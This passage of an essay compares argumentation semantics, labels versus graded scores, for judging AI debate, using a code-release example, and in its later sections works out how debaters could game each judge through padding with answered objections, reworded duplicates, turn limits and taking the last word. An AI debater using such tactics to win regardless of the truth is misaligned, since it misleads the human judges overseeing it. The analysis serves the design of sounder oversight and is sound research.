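These reasons are only as good as the unchallenged arguments behind them. The label on b shows that the graph contains no attack on b, but not that b is true. The opposing debater may have run out of turns. The procedure would also miss the hard-to-find errors that *Debate update* describes, because a debater has to identify a specific target before an objection can be added to the graph as an arrow.

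The labels also treat all accepted arguments alike. Argument b gets the same label whether it comes from a server log or from someone's vague recollection. If the judge resolved the standoff in favour of e, c would be accepted, just as it would be if the debaters had raised twenty serious objections and answered them all. A judge deciding whether to release code would probably want to know how strong the answers were. One remedy is to use credibility to decide which attacks enter the graph, but the labels still don't show how close the decision was.

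### Cycles with an odd number of attacks

Admissibility has a strange consequence when an odd number of arguments attack each other in a circle. Suppose three engineers all say the load test was misconfigured. The first says the second was not there, the second says the same of the third, and the third says the same of the first. If their statements are p, q and r, then p attacks q, q attacks r and r attacks p. Each also attacks a. As before, nobody disputes the passwords.

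No admissible set can contain p, because the set would also need q, the only attacker of r, and p attacks q. The same reasoning rules out q and r. Grounded and preferred semantics therefore leave all three statements undecided, along with a and the root claim c. If the circle had two or four engineers, preferred semantics would produce two extensions, both containing c. Baroni and colleagues report that the philosopher John Pollock found this difference between odd and even cycles problematic.

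CF2, a semantics Baroni and Giacomin introduced in 2003, treats odd and even cycles alike. It divides the graph into strongly connected components, groups in which you can get from any argument to any other by following the arrows. It starts with the groups that nothing outside them attacks. Within each group it picks a maximal conflict-free set, meaning you can't add another argument without creating a conflict. It then removes any argument in later groups that the chosen ones attack and continues with what remains.

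For the three engineers, the first group is {p, q, r}, and CF2 can choose any one of its members. Each choice removes a, so c is accepted in all three extensions. For the original code change, CF2 gives the same two extensions as preferred semantics.

But CF2 gives up admissibility. If it accepts p, it can't show a judge an accepted argument that answers r's attack, because only q attacks r, and p attacks q. Whether c should be accepted is also debatable, because the engineers agree on the point that matters but possibly none of them was there.

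Cramer and van der Torre (2019) object in *SCF2* that CF2 also gives odd results for even cycles. Take six arguments in a circle, each of which attacks the next. The set containing the first and fourth is conflict-free, and none of the other four can join it, so CF2 allows it as an extension. But this extension leaves out the third argument even though that argument's only attacker, the second, is also left out. The same is true of the sixth argument, whose only attacker is the fifth.

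Their own semantics, SCF2, satisfies two principles that together rule out such results:

- If neither an argument nor any of its attackers lies on an odd cycle, an extension that contains none of the attackers must contain the argument. In the circle of six, this leaves only the two sets of alternating arguments.
- If every extension attacks an argument, deleting that argument must not change the extensions. Cramer and van der Torre reason that nobody in a debate would put forward an argument that every position rejects.

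The second principle would be useful in AI debate because a debater could not change the result by adding an argument that every position rejects. Grounded semantics also satisfies it, but preferred, stable and ordinary CF2 semantics do not. Cramer and van der Torre designed SCF2 to match what people consider a rational judgement. They cite experiments in which CF2 predicted people's answers better than grounded or preferred semantics did.

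Stable semantics handles odd cycles worst. A stable extension must settle every argument as accepted or rejected, which is impossible in a cycle of three attacks unless an accepted argument outside the cycle attacks one of its members. A single unbroken cycle of this kind leaves the whole graph without a stable extension, even if the cycle has no connection to the root claim.

Stable semantics may accept an outside argument just because it breaks the cycle. Suppose a debater adds the unrelated arguments p, q and r to the original code change, and e is the only outside argument that attacks p. Any stable extension must now contain e, since nothing else breaks the cycle, so it must reject d and accept c. The debater would win the dispute about passwords without adding any evidence about them. Grounded, preferred and CF2 semantics prevent this because they satisfy directionality, which means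 that a new argument can change an old one's label only by attacking it, directly or through other arguments.

### Systems that give the labels to an AI model

Several recent systems compute grounded labels and pass them to a language model, which makes the decision. ArgCheck (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this for fact-checking. According to *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, it collects evidence, records which sources take priority, and uses grounded semantics to select the evidence that guides the model's verdict.

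LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang, Li and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on ASPIC+, a formal system for constructing arguments from rules. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+* describes how the system combines a knowledge base with strict rules, whose conclusions follow with certainty, and defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them. "Code that fails a load test is unsafe" would be a defeasible rule, and b gives a reason not to apply it. Preferences between rules help settle conflicts. LLM-ASPIC+ extracts these preferences, computes the grounded extension, and uses it to guide the language model that gives the final answer.

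The combination of ASPIC+ and grounded semantics also has uses outside language models. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ Under Incomplete Information* studies it because of its applications in criminal investigation at the Netherlands Police. The paper also examines stability, or whether further information could still change a conclusion's status. A judge could use the same check to decide whether to let a debate continue.

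*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* tests its own method, Qlt-Arg, in which the more credible of two contradictory passages attacks the other. In one case, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but according to the body of the report, the oesophagus tore when the man vomited. The headline had a credibility score of 0.40 and the passage from the body had 0.62, so the passage attacked the headline. The language model answered "yes" when given only the evidence, but correctly answered "no" when also given the scores and labels. The attack would have been the same if the scores had differed by 0.01 instead of 0.22.

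Every arrow in these graphs runs from a more credible passage to a less credible one, so the graphs have no cycles and leave no passage undecided. But the labels often don't distinguish between passages, because all of them are accepted. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension included every passage for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, a dataset about conflicting evidence, and for 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench, two other fact-checking datasets.

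On CONFACT, the researchers varied what the model received along with the ten passages:

| Added to the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.23% |
| Credibility scores | 78.52% |
| Acceptance labels | 76.72% |
| Both | 80.33% |

The labels reduced accuracy on their own and helped only when the model could also see the credibility scores. The differences are small, but they suggest that a judge should see both the label and the reason one passage defeats another. The researchers also tried using Qlt-Arg only when the grounded extension left out at least one passage. Across the three datasets, with five or ten passages per question, this was 0.17 to 3.08 percentage points more accurate than giving the same model only the evidence, but on CONFACT it was less accurate than using Qlt-Arg for every question.

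*ArgRE* (2026) shows that a system can lose compliance coverage by keeping only accepted arguments. Its AI agents negotiate software requirements, and the system keeps a requirement only if it has a complete chain of defence. The system scored 84.7% for compliance coverage, compared with 98.2% without the argumentation step. Switching from grounded semantics to the less cautious preferred semantics did not change the score.

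## Degrees between 0 and 1: the graded output

A gradual semantics gives each argument a number instead of a label, so a judge can see that one objection is stronger than another. In *Graduality in Argumentation* (2005), Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex wanted to sort arguments into more levels than "selected" and "non-selected", and proposed calculating each argument's value in two steps. Most gradual semantics still use two steps, according to *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026).

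### Combining attackers, then adjusting the score

The first step, aggregation, combines the degrees of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number. The second step, influence, uses that number to raise or lower the argument's base score.

A program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose degrees equal their base scores, and works towards the root claim. If attacks form a cycle, it can instead set each argument's degree to its base score and apply the formula repeatedly until the degrees stop changing, though with some formulas and graphs they never stop.

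The simplest formula here, the weighted h-categorizer, divides an argument's base score by 1 + N, where N is the sum of its attackers' degrees. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues created it in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) by adding base scores to an older formula. Oren and Yun use it to work back from degrees to base scores.

The h-categorizer has no place for supports. DF-QuAD does, and Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It combines the attackers by multiplying the amounts by which they fall short of 1:

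A = 1 − (1 − degree of attacker 1) × (1 − degree of attacker 2) × …

Two attackers with degrees of 0.5 give A = 0.75, and no number of attackers can take A above 1. The supporters' total, S, comes from the same formula, and either total is 0 if there is nothing to combine. The influence step depends on which total is larger:

- If A ≥ S, degree = base score × (1 − (A − S)).
- If S > A, degree = base score + (1 − base score) × (S − A).

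Quadratic energy adds the degrees instead. Let D be the sum of the supporters' degrees minus the sum of the attackers' degrees, and let h = D² / (1 + D²). Then:

- If D ≤ 0, degree = base score × (1 − h).
- If D > 0, degree = base score + (1 − base score) × h.

Because D is squared, small imbalances barely change the degree. A difference of 0.1 moves it about 1% of the way to 0 or 1, while a difference of 1 moves it halfway.

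The Euler-based semantics of Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, puts the same difference D in an exponent:

degree = 1 − (1 − base score²) / (1 + base score × eᴰ)

It limits the effect of attacks more than the other three do, and attacks can never push a degree below the square of the base score. Amgoud and Ben-Naim define it only for graphs without cycles and for base scores below 1.

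### The code change in numbers

Suppose every argument about the code change has a base score of 0.5. The h-categorizer gives the following results:

1. Nothing attacks b, so its degree is 0.5.
2. Only b attacks a, so the degree of a is 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.333.
3. Arguments d and e attack each other and have the same base score, so they share a degree x, where x = 0.5 / (1 + x). The solution is 0.366. A program that starts from 0.5 gets 0.333, then 0.375, 0.364 and 0.367, and soon settles there.
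4. Both a and d attack c, so the degree of c is 0.5 / (1 + 0.333 + 0.366) = 0.294.

Under DF-QuAD, the degree of argument a is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Arguments d and e each have degree x, where x = 0.5 × (1 − x), so x is 0.333. The combined attack on c is 1 − 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.5, which halves its score to 0.25.

Because this graph has no supports, quadratic energy simplifies to the base score divided by 1 + N², where N is the sum of the attackers' degrees. The degree of a is 0.5 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.4. The degrees of d and e both satisfy x = 0.5 / (1 + x²), which gives 0.424. The degrees of c's two attackers add up to 0.824, so c gets 0.5 / (1 + 0.824²) = 0.298.

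With base scores of 1, the steps are the same. The h-categorizer gives b a degree of 1 and a a degree of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Arguments d and e have the same degree x, where x = 1 / (1 + x), so x is 0.618. Argument c then gets 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.618) = 0.472. Under quadratic energy, d and e get 0.682, and c gets 1 / (1 + (0.5 + 0.682)²) = 0.417.

| Argument | h-categorizer, base scores 0.5 | DF-QuAD, base scores 0.5 | Quadratic energy, base scores 0.5 | h-categorizer, base scores 1 | Quadratic energy, base scores 1 |
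|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: "it fails the load test" | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| b: "the load test was misconfigured" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| c: "this code change is safe to release" | 0.294 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.472 | 0.417 |
| d and e: the two traces | 0.366 | 0.333 | 0.424 | 0.618 | 0.682 |

DF-QuAD has no unique solution when the base scores are 1, because it requires d = 1 − e and e = 1 − d, and any two degrees that add up to 1 satisfy both. The Euler-based formula has a solution for base scores of 0.5 despite the cycle. It gives c a degree of 0.381, higher than the other three do.

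None of these figures means the change is probably unsafe. In a graph with only attacks, a degree cannot exceed the base score. Amgoud and colleagues prove this for every rule that satisfies a short list of basic principles. If c starts at 0.5 and a program returns "true" only above 0.5, it will return "false" however well the debater replies to the objections. The debater would need a supporting argument or a higher base score to change that result.

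Suppose the debater adds that the change ran for a week on a test server without faults, and this argument also has a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the support cancels the combined attack of 0.5, and c returns to 0.5. Under quadratic energy, c rises only to 0.453, because the attackers' sum of 0.824 still exceeds the support.

The formulas also respond differently to better evidence. Suppose the judge learns that the second trace is far more reliable than the first and raises the base score of e from 0.5 to 0.9:

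| Degree of c | h-categorizer | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| e has a base score of 0.5 | 0.294 | 0.250 | 0.298 |
| e has a base score of 0.9 | 0.307 | 0.341 | 0.337 |

DF-QuAD's result goes from the lowest to the highest. Under the h-categorizer, a single attacker can at most halve the degree of its target, so with the better evidence for e, d falls only from 0.366 to 0.295. Under DF-QuAD, d falls from 0.333 to 0.091. A judge who had just decided the dispute about passwords would probably expect c to rise by more than 0.013.

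### Principles for comparing formulas

Researchers compare formulas by checking them against general principles, and five are particularly relevant to a judge:

- **Anonymity.** An argument's degree depends on the base scores and the arrows, not on the argument's name or author.
- **Independence.** An argument has no effect on another if no chain of arrows connects them, whatever direction the arrows point.
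- **Maximality.** An argument that nothing attacks keeps its base score. In graphs with supports, the corresponding principle is called stability and covers arguments with neither attackers nor supporters.
- **Void precedence.** When base scores are equal, an argument that nothing attacks ranks above every argument that something attacks.
- **Monotonic response to attackers.** Adding an attacker or strengthening one never raises the target's degree. Stricter versions say that the degree must fall if the attacker's own degree is above 0.

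Principles can expose faults in a scoring formula. DF-QuAD replaced an earlier formula, QuAD, which averages the effects of attack and support. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018) give the example of an argument with one supporter of degree 0.8 and two attackers of degrees 0.8 and 0.9. Under QuAD, this evidence raises a base score of 0.2 to 0.422 but lowers a base score of 0.7 to 0.477. It makes little sense for the same evidence to count in favour of a weak claim and against a strong one. DF-QuAD lowers both scores, to 0.164 and 0.574.

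Anonymity, independence and maximality are hard to object to. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) proves independence for DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics. But anonymity creates a problem in debate. A rule that uses only scores and arrows treats the same point in different words as two separate arguments, so someone has to merge them before the calculation.

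Void precedence is more debatable. *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2013) proposed it because they hold that an attack always weakens its target, even if someone has answered the attack. In the dispute about the load test alone, with base scores of 1, the h-categorizer assigns degrees of 1 to b, 0.5 to a and 0.667 to c. So c ranks below b even though b has answered the only objection to c. An extension-based semantics would accept both b and c.

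DF-QuAD violates void precedence here. It gives b and c a degree of 1 and gives a a degree of 0, so c scores as if nobody had raised the objection. That seems the better result for this dispute. If the load test was certainly misconfigured, its failure is no evidence against the code, yet the h-categorizer still lowers c's score by a third.

Whether an attack should be able to reduce its target to 0 depends on what the arguments say. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, give the example of someone who argues that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. The reply that Tweety is a penguin destroys this argument. But if one person says a restaurant has the best Mexican food and another prefers a different restaurant, neither opinion destroys the other. The graph shows both kinds of attack with the same arrow, so Amgoud and Ben-Naim choose a cautious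 principle called resilience, under which an argument whose base score is strictly between 0 and 1 can never get a degree of 0 or 1.

Even a monotonic response to attackers has critics. *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) points out that a foolish objection can damage the credibility of the side that makes it. Averaging the attackers would reflect this, because adding a weak objection to a strong one would reduce their combined weight. Whether people judge arguments in line with any of these principles is an empirical question.

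### One strong objection or several weak ones

Reasonable rules disagree most clearly when one argument faces more objections but another faces stronger ones. Suppose a team is considering two code changes. The first faces two objections, each answered by an undisputed argument. The second faces one unanswered objection. Every argument has a base score of 1.

Amgoud and colleagues use a graph of this shape to compare the h-categorizer with two other rules of their own. The max-based rule divides the base score by 1 plus the degree of the strongest attacker and ignores the rest. The card-based rule divides it by 1 plus the number of attackers plus their average degree, where only attackers with base scores above 0 count. The table adds results for DF-QuAD and quadratic energy:

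| Rule | Change with two answered objections | Change with one unanswered objection |
|---|---|---|
| Max-based | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Card-based | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| h-categorizer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DF-QuAD | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Amgoud and colleagues argue that whether the quality or the number of attackers should come first depends on the question. If a Fields medallist says one thing and three students say the opposite, most people would believe the medallist, so quality should decide. If the question is which YouTuber is best, the number of people who follow someone else might matter more than who they are. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no rule can always give priority to both quality and number, and that a rule that always gives priority to one of them cannot let several weak attackers exactly balance a strong one.

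For AI debate, the quality of objections seems more important than their number. But the max-based rule takes this too far, because a second serious objection has no effect unless it is stronger than the first. The rule also never takes away more than half of an argument's base score, however many objections there are.

The choice of rule can move an argument from first place to last. In *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory*, Libman, Oren and Yun (2024) compare four arguments, one of which has a base score of 0.92, more than twice that of any other. That argument ranks first under the max-based rule with a degree of 0.58, second under the h-categorizer with 0.38, and last under the card-based rule with 0.17.

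Even rules that take every attacker into account can rank the same attacks differently. Munro and colleagues compare six attackers of degree 0.2 with a single attacker of degree 1. Quadratic energy adds the six degrees to get 1.2, so the six together weaken their target more than the single attacker does. DF-QuAD combines them into about 0.74, so they weaken it less.

### The case for degrees

Supporters of degrees say that labels are too coarse for many decisions. In an example from Amgoud and Ben-Naim's 2013 paper, one doctor recommends surgery for a patient with cancer, and another replies that it has a low probability of helping. The reply weakens the case for surgery but does not defeat it, because a small chance may still be worth taking. A label of "rejected" would not show that the case still has some strength.

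The number of objections can matter too. In an example from Vesic and Doder's course slides, *An Introduction to Computational Argumentation Semantics (4/5)* (2024), someone claims that a candidate is the best person for a job. The objections are that she has too little teaching experience, has never published in the field and is not fluent in English. If each argument has a base score of 1, the h-categorizer lowers the claim's score to 0.5 after one objection, 0.33 after two and 0.25 after three. An extension-based semantics rejects the claim after the first objection, and later objections don't change that result.

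Degrees also reflect the quality of evidence. Suppose argument b gets a base score of 0.9 if it comes from a server log and 0.3 if it comes from someone's vague recollection. If the other base scores are 0.5, the h-categorizer gives c a degree of 0.307 with the log and 0.286 with the recollection. The difference is small but in the right direction, and a judge who corrects a base score can see the effect at once.

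Degrees also rank the arguments. With base scores of 1, the h-categorizer puts b first, then d and e tied, then a, then c. The judge can see from this ranking that the load test is a weaker objection to release than the first trace, so the passwords deserve attention first.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim recommend graded evaluation mainly for decisions. They accept that extension-based semantics may suit reasoning about contradictory statements, where a single contradiction is enough to defeat an argument. Releasing code is a decision, but many AI debates would be about factual questions, such as whether the log contains passwords. Amgoud and Ben-Naim also hold that degrees have meaning only in comparison with each other. On that view, a judge can learn nothing from c's degree of 0.294 alone, and reading it as a probability would need a separate justification.

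### The formula as a judgement

The main reply to this case is that someone has to choose the formula, and the choice affects the result as much as the evidence does. Amgoud and Ben-Naim illustrate this in their paper on the Euler-based semantics with a weak argument that has a base score of 0.10 and one supporter of degree 0.99. For the same argument and supporter, DF-QuAD gives 0.991, which is higher than the supporter's own degree, while quadratic energy gives 0.545 and the Euler-based semantics gives 0.22. The longer journal version uses powers of 2 instead of e, which gives 0.17.

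They object to DF-QuAD's large jump because a good supporter cannot always repair a bad argument. For example, someone might argue that one Italian restaurant must be good because another one is. Learning that both use the same products strengthens the argument a little, but the restaurants may still have different chefs.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier formulas give counterintuitive results even in small graphs without cycles. In one example, the claim that AI's effect on employment is uncertain has a base score of 0.5, an attacker scored 0.9 and two supporters scored 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's degree is 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.19 under DF-QuAD.

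Alfano and colleagues say that different formulas can give opposite results. In this example, that depends on a score of 0.62 from a fourth formula, which treats arguments like neurons in a network. But the formula as they print it gives about 0.35, so all four formulas lower the claim's score and differ only in how much.

They have a specific complaint about each formula:

- **Euler-based.** An argument with a base score of 1 keeps a degree of 1 whatever attacks it. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Amgoud and Ben-Naim exclude base scores of 1.
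- **DF-QuAD.** One attacker of degree 1 reduces its target to 0, whatever the target's base score. If another attacker and a supporter join it, both also of degree 1, the target returns to its full base score.
- **Quadratic energy.** Only the difference between the two sides counts. If every argument has a base score of 1, a claim with two attackers and no supporters gets 0.2, and so does a claim with 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters.

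Their own rule addresses the last complaint by comparing the difference with the total amount of argument. It multiplies D by its absolute value and divides by the sum of all the attackers' and supporters' degrees. A second version divides by the larger side's sum instead. In the standard setting, the influence step adds half of the result to the base score and limits the total to between 0 and 1. The rule is named after the "rectified linear unit" used in neural networks, which has a similar cut-off straight line.

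Suppose a claim with a base score of 1 has 12 attackers and 10 supporters, all of degree 1. D is −2, and the adjusted difference is −2 × 2 / 22 = −0.18. The claim therefore gets 0.91, compared with 0.2 under quadratic energy. The higher score is reasonable because a nearly balanced dispute should leave a claim close to its base score. With two attackers of degree 1 and no supporters, D is still −2, but the claim gets 0.

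But the first complaint about DF-QuAD also applies to the new rule, because a single attacker of degree 1 still reduces a claim with a base score of 0.5 to 0. In the code change with base scores of 0.5, the rule gives 0.25 for a, 0.333 for d and e, and only 0.208 for c, the lowest result of any formula here. Alfano and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies twelve principles, but resilience is not among them. Their tests on generated graphs confirm that it behaves as designed, but the claim that its results are more intuitive is their own judgement.

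Munro and colleagues question a different assumption, that attacks and supports should count equally. Under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength balance each other. In a criminal trial, however, the presumption of innocence means the prosecution needs more evidence than the defence. Munro and colleagues therefore propose an aggregative semantics that combines the attackers with one function and the supporters with another, then uses a third function to combine both results with the base score.

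In one example, a claim with a base score of 0.5 has attackers with degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 and supporters with degrees of 0.8 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.47, and the other two standard formulas give 0.5. Munro and colleagues get 0.73 by multiplying the attackers' degrees, so the attack is strong only if every attacker is strong, and by giving the supporters a combined weight of 1 because there are two of them.

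A rule can also include a threshold, so that a claim of innocence survives until the evidence of guilt reaches a certain weight. In another of their examples, raising one attacker's base score from 0.59 to 0.60 reduces the claim's degree from 0.60 to 0.03. A threshold may suit a trial, but it loses the gradual response to small changes that is one of the main attractions of degrees.

Munro and colleagues applied 515 semantics to a single graph to show how much the choice of semantics matters. They built 512 by using eight functions in every combination for the three steps, and the other three were the standard formulas. The main claim had a base score of 0.5. The standard formulas gave it 0.49 or 0.50, but the full set gave results across the whole range from 0 to 1.

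This overstates how far sensible formulas disagree, because many of the combinations violate basic principles, such as the rule that a claim should lose strength when its attackers outweigh its supporters. The close agreement of the three standard formulas is weak evidence that they agree in general, since they all treat attack and support symmetrically and the two sides in this graph were almost equal. In the employment example, where the sides were unequal, the same formulas gave values from 0.19 to 0.41.

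Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues, who study QuAD as a decision tool, conclude that the search for a "universally best" method is ill-posed. They recommend comparing methods in context, with help from experts in the decision at hand, and looking at the methods' assumptions as well as their outputs. Defenders of degrees can fairly answer that principles make those assumptions explicit, so people can debate them before seeing a result.

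In AI debate, a developer would have to choose the formula before the debate begins. For the code change, it might be sensible to presume a release is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, and so to give attacks on c more weight. The wording of the root claim would then matter too, because the same formula would favour release if the claim were "this code change is unsafe".

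## Where the two outputs disagree, and how debaters could exploit each

In the dispute about the load test alone, with base scores of 1, grounded semantics accepts the root claim c and DF-QuAD gives it a score of 1, but the h-categorizer gives it only 0.667. Since DF-QuAD also outputs a number and agrees with the label, the h-categorizer's disagreement comes from its formula rather than from the use of numerical scores.

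### When degrees reproduce the labels

With base scores of 1 and no supports, DF-QuAD simplifies to a product:

degree(x) = (1 − degree of attacker 1) × (1 − degree of attacker 2) × …

When every base score is 1, DF-QuAD gives an unattacked argument a degree of 1. An attacked argument gets 1 if all its attackers have 0, and 0 if any attacker has 1. The labels "accepted" and "rejected" are assigned by the same rules. In a graph without cycles, a program can apply these rules from the unattacked arguments to the root claim, so every degree is 0 or 1 and matches the grounded label. With base scores below 1, the two outputs no longer match because some degrees fall between 0 and 1. Cycles also prevent a match, since a standoff like the one between the two traces leaves DF-QuAD with many solutions.

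Amgoud and Beuselinck (2021), in *Equivalence of Semantics in Argumentation*, prove similar results for graphs with cycles, again with attacks only and base scores of 1. One of the formulas they study, the trust-based semantics, repeatedly moves each argument's degree halfway towards 1 minus the degree of its strongest attacker. The degrees settle at 1 for arguments that grounded semantics accepts, 0 for those it rejects and 0.5 for those it leaves undecided. The max-based rule, which also considers only the strongest attacker, never reverses the order of the grounded labels but makes finer distinctions within them. For the full code change, including the passwords, the results are:

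| Argument | Grounded label | Trust-based | Max-based | h-categorizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: "the load test was misconfigured" | accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d and e: the two traces | undecided | 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| c: "this code change is safe to release" | undecided | 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.472 |
| a: "it fails the load test" | rejected | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the max-based rule, undecided arguments always get a degree of 0.618, accepted ones get more and rejected ones get less. A judge could recover the labels from the degrees, but the differences can be tiny. In a chain of six arguments, each attacking the next, the degrees are 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.6, 0.625 and 0.615. The fifth argument is accepted and the sixth rejected, yet their degrees differ by 0.01.

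The h-categorizer ranks a, which is labelled rejected, above c, which is labelled undecided, because it counts all of an argument's attackers and c has two. Amgoud and Beuselinck prove that its ranking can contradict the order given by grounded, preferred and stable semantics. In *A Ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation Based on Serialisability*, Blümel and Thimm similarly find that most methods for ranking arguments do not guarantee that admissible arguments rank above inadmissible ones.

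The theorems offer limited reassurance to a developer who wants to use base scores. Amgoud and Beuselinck show that when base scores differ, even the trust-based and max-based rules can rank the same two arguments in opposite orders.

### Rewards for padding

A debater who knows which output the judge will see can choose arguments to suit it. The examples here and in the discussion of last words are calculations of what a debater could gain, not observations of how debaters behave.

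Suppose the opponent of release raises ten objections to c, and the other debater answers each one with a reply that nothing attacks. Grounded semantics rejects all ten objections and accepts c. Under the h-categorizer with base scores of 1, each objection still has a degree of 0.5, so together they lower c from 1 to 1 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 0.167.

| Answered objections | Grounded label of c | h-categorizer, base scores 1 | Quadratic energy, base scores 1 | DF-QuAD, base scores 1 | DF-QuAD, base scores 0.5 |
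|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepted | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | accepted | 0.667 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.375 |
| 3 | accepted | 0.400 | 0.308 | 1.000 | 0.211 |
| 10 | accepted | 0.167 | 0.038 | 1.000 | 0.028 |

A debater can lower the graded score of a claim c by padding the debate with objections, even if every objection is answered. Under the h-categorizer, three answered objections are enough to rank c below the objections. DF-QuAD resists this padding only if the replies have the maximum score of 1. If every argument has a base score of 0.5, each reply only halves the score of the objection it answers, and ten such objections reduce c's score almost to 0.

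A lower degree is sometimes right, because a judge should be less sure of a claim that needs ten good replies than of one that needs none. The label on c depends on all ten replies, and if each has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 35%. DF-QuAD likewise gives c a degree of 0.35 if the replies have base scores of 0.9 and every other argument has a base score of 1. But the h-categorizer lowers c's degree even when every reply is certain.

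Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, state a general rule for the h-categorizer on trees of attacks. Attaching any new group of arguments to a node that counts against the root claim raises the root claim's degree, while attaching it to the root claim or one of its defenders lowers that degree. Only the place of attachment determines the direction, so an objection to the root claim or a defender lowers the root claim's degree even if the objection fails completely.

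Both sides can use this rule. In the dispute about the load test, c has a degree of 0.667. If c's defender adds three more objections to a, and somebody answers all three, a falls from 0.5 to 0.286 and c rises to 0.778.

The h-categorizer also penalises debaters who raise an objection to their own claim and answer it, because doing so lowers the claim's degree. Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2021), in *A parametrized ranking-based semantics compatible with persuasion principles*, point out that speakers often persuade an audience this way. Void precedence, the principle that an unattacked argument ranks above every attacked one of equal base score, has the same drawback. How people rate a claim after someone has answered an objection to it is a separate, empirical question.

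A debater can also pad the graph by repeating one objection in different words. *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David, 2021) extends the h-categorizer to account for similarity between attackers, as an alternative to merging the duplicates. Either approach could remove the advantage of rewording, but not that of raising ten different weak objections.

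If the debate has a turn limit, debaters can also exploit labels by padding, raising more objections than the other side has turns to answer. The defender of c has to answer every objection, so if there is time for only nine replies, the tenth objection defeats c.

### Rewards for the last word

Suppose c has a base score of 0.5 and faces one unanswered objection with a base score of 0.1. Grounded semantics ignores base scores and rejects c. DF-QuAD lowers c's score only to 0.45, which seems more sensible for an objection that hardly anyone would believe.

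The debater who speaks last can always leave an argument unanswered. Under grounded semantics, an opponent of c who speaks last can therefore get it rejected with any objection, however weak, and a defender who speaks last can rescue it with an equally weak reply. If a serious objection has a base score of 0.9 and the defender's final reply has 0.1, grounded semantics accepts c because the objection has been answered. DF-QuAD gives the objection 0.81 and c only 0.095, so the judge can see that the reply barely weakened the objection.

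Speaking last is still an advantage with graded scores, but how much it helps depends on the base score of the final argument. Under DF-QuAD, an unanswered objection with a base score of 0.9 would reduce c from 0.5 to 0.05. The last speaker would therefore try to make the objection sound credible to whoever sets the base scores.

Banning new objections in the closing turn would help only in part, because a reply in that turn is also an attack that the other side cannot answer. Developers could also discard attacks by arguments less credible than their targets, as Qlt-Arg does. That would remove the objection with a score of 0.1, but an objection with a score of 0.51 would still lead to c being rejected outright, while one with a score of 0.49 would have no effect. Letting the debate continue until both sides have nothing to add avoids the problem but takes more of the judge's time.

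### Agents that choose arguments to move a degree

Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues simulated debates that end in this way, using simple programs (agents) rather than people or language models. Each agent had a random part of the same tree of attacks, and its opinion was the h-categorizer's degree for the root claim in that part.

In each round, every agent could add an argument to a public graph. An agent chose at random among the arguments that would bring the public degree closer to its own opinion. If the public degree was already close enough, the agent could add any argument that kept it there. Agents could then learn each other's arguments, and were more likely to learn those that had moved the public degree toward their own opinions.

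In one of the paper's examples, these rules lead an agent with an opinion of 0.75 to act oddly. It opens by attacking the root claim, because an unattacked claim has a degree of 1, which is higher than its opinion. In later rounds, it adds two replies to its own objection. An AI debater rewarded for winning would have no reason to stop at 0.75.

The test of each hypothesis used 1,000 debates with seven agents and 20 arguments. Agents that knew more arguments at the start ended with a public degree closer to their opinion (the correlation with final distance was −0.41). Having several agents with identical knowledge helped less, with a correlation of −0.29. The public graph counted a repeated argument only once, so a group of identical agents with little knowledge did no better than one such agent.

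When agents learned more readily, the outcome also came closer to a reference value computed from everybody's arguments, with a correlation of −0.55 between readiness to learn and distance from that value. The correlation almost vanished, at −0.06, when the agents' votes on arguments set the base scores. Changing how a system obtains base scores can remove a property its designers wanted.

Nothing in the simulation is true or false, so it cannot show whether the correct side tends to win. It does suggest that a debater with more arguments to choose from can shift a degree in its favor regardless of who is right. The agents could not invent arguments and chose at random among helpful moves. A trained debater could look for the most effective move, so the simulation may understate this advantage.

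### Combining sets and strengths

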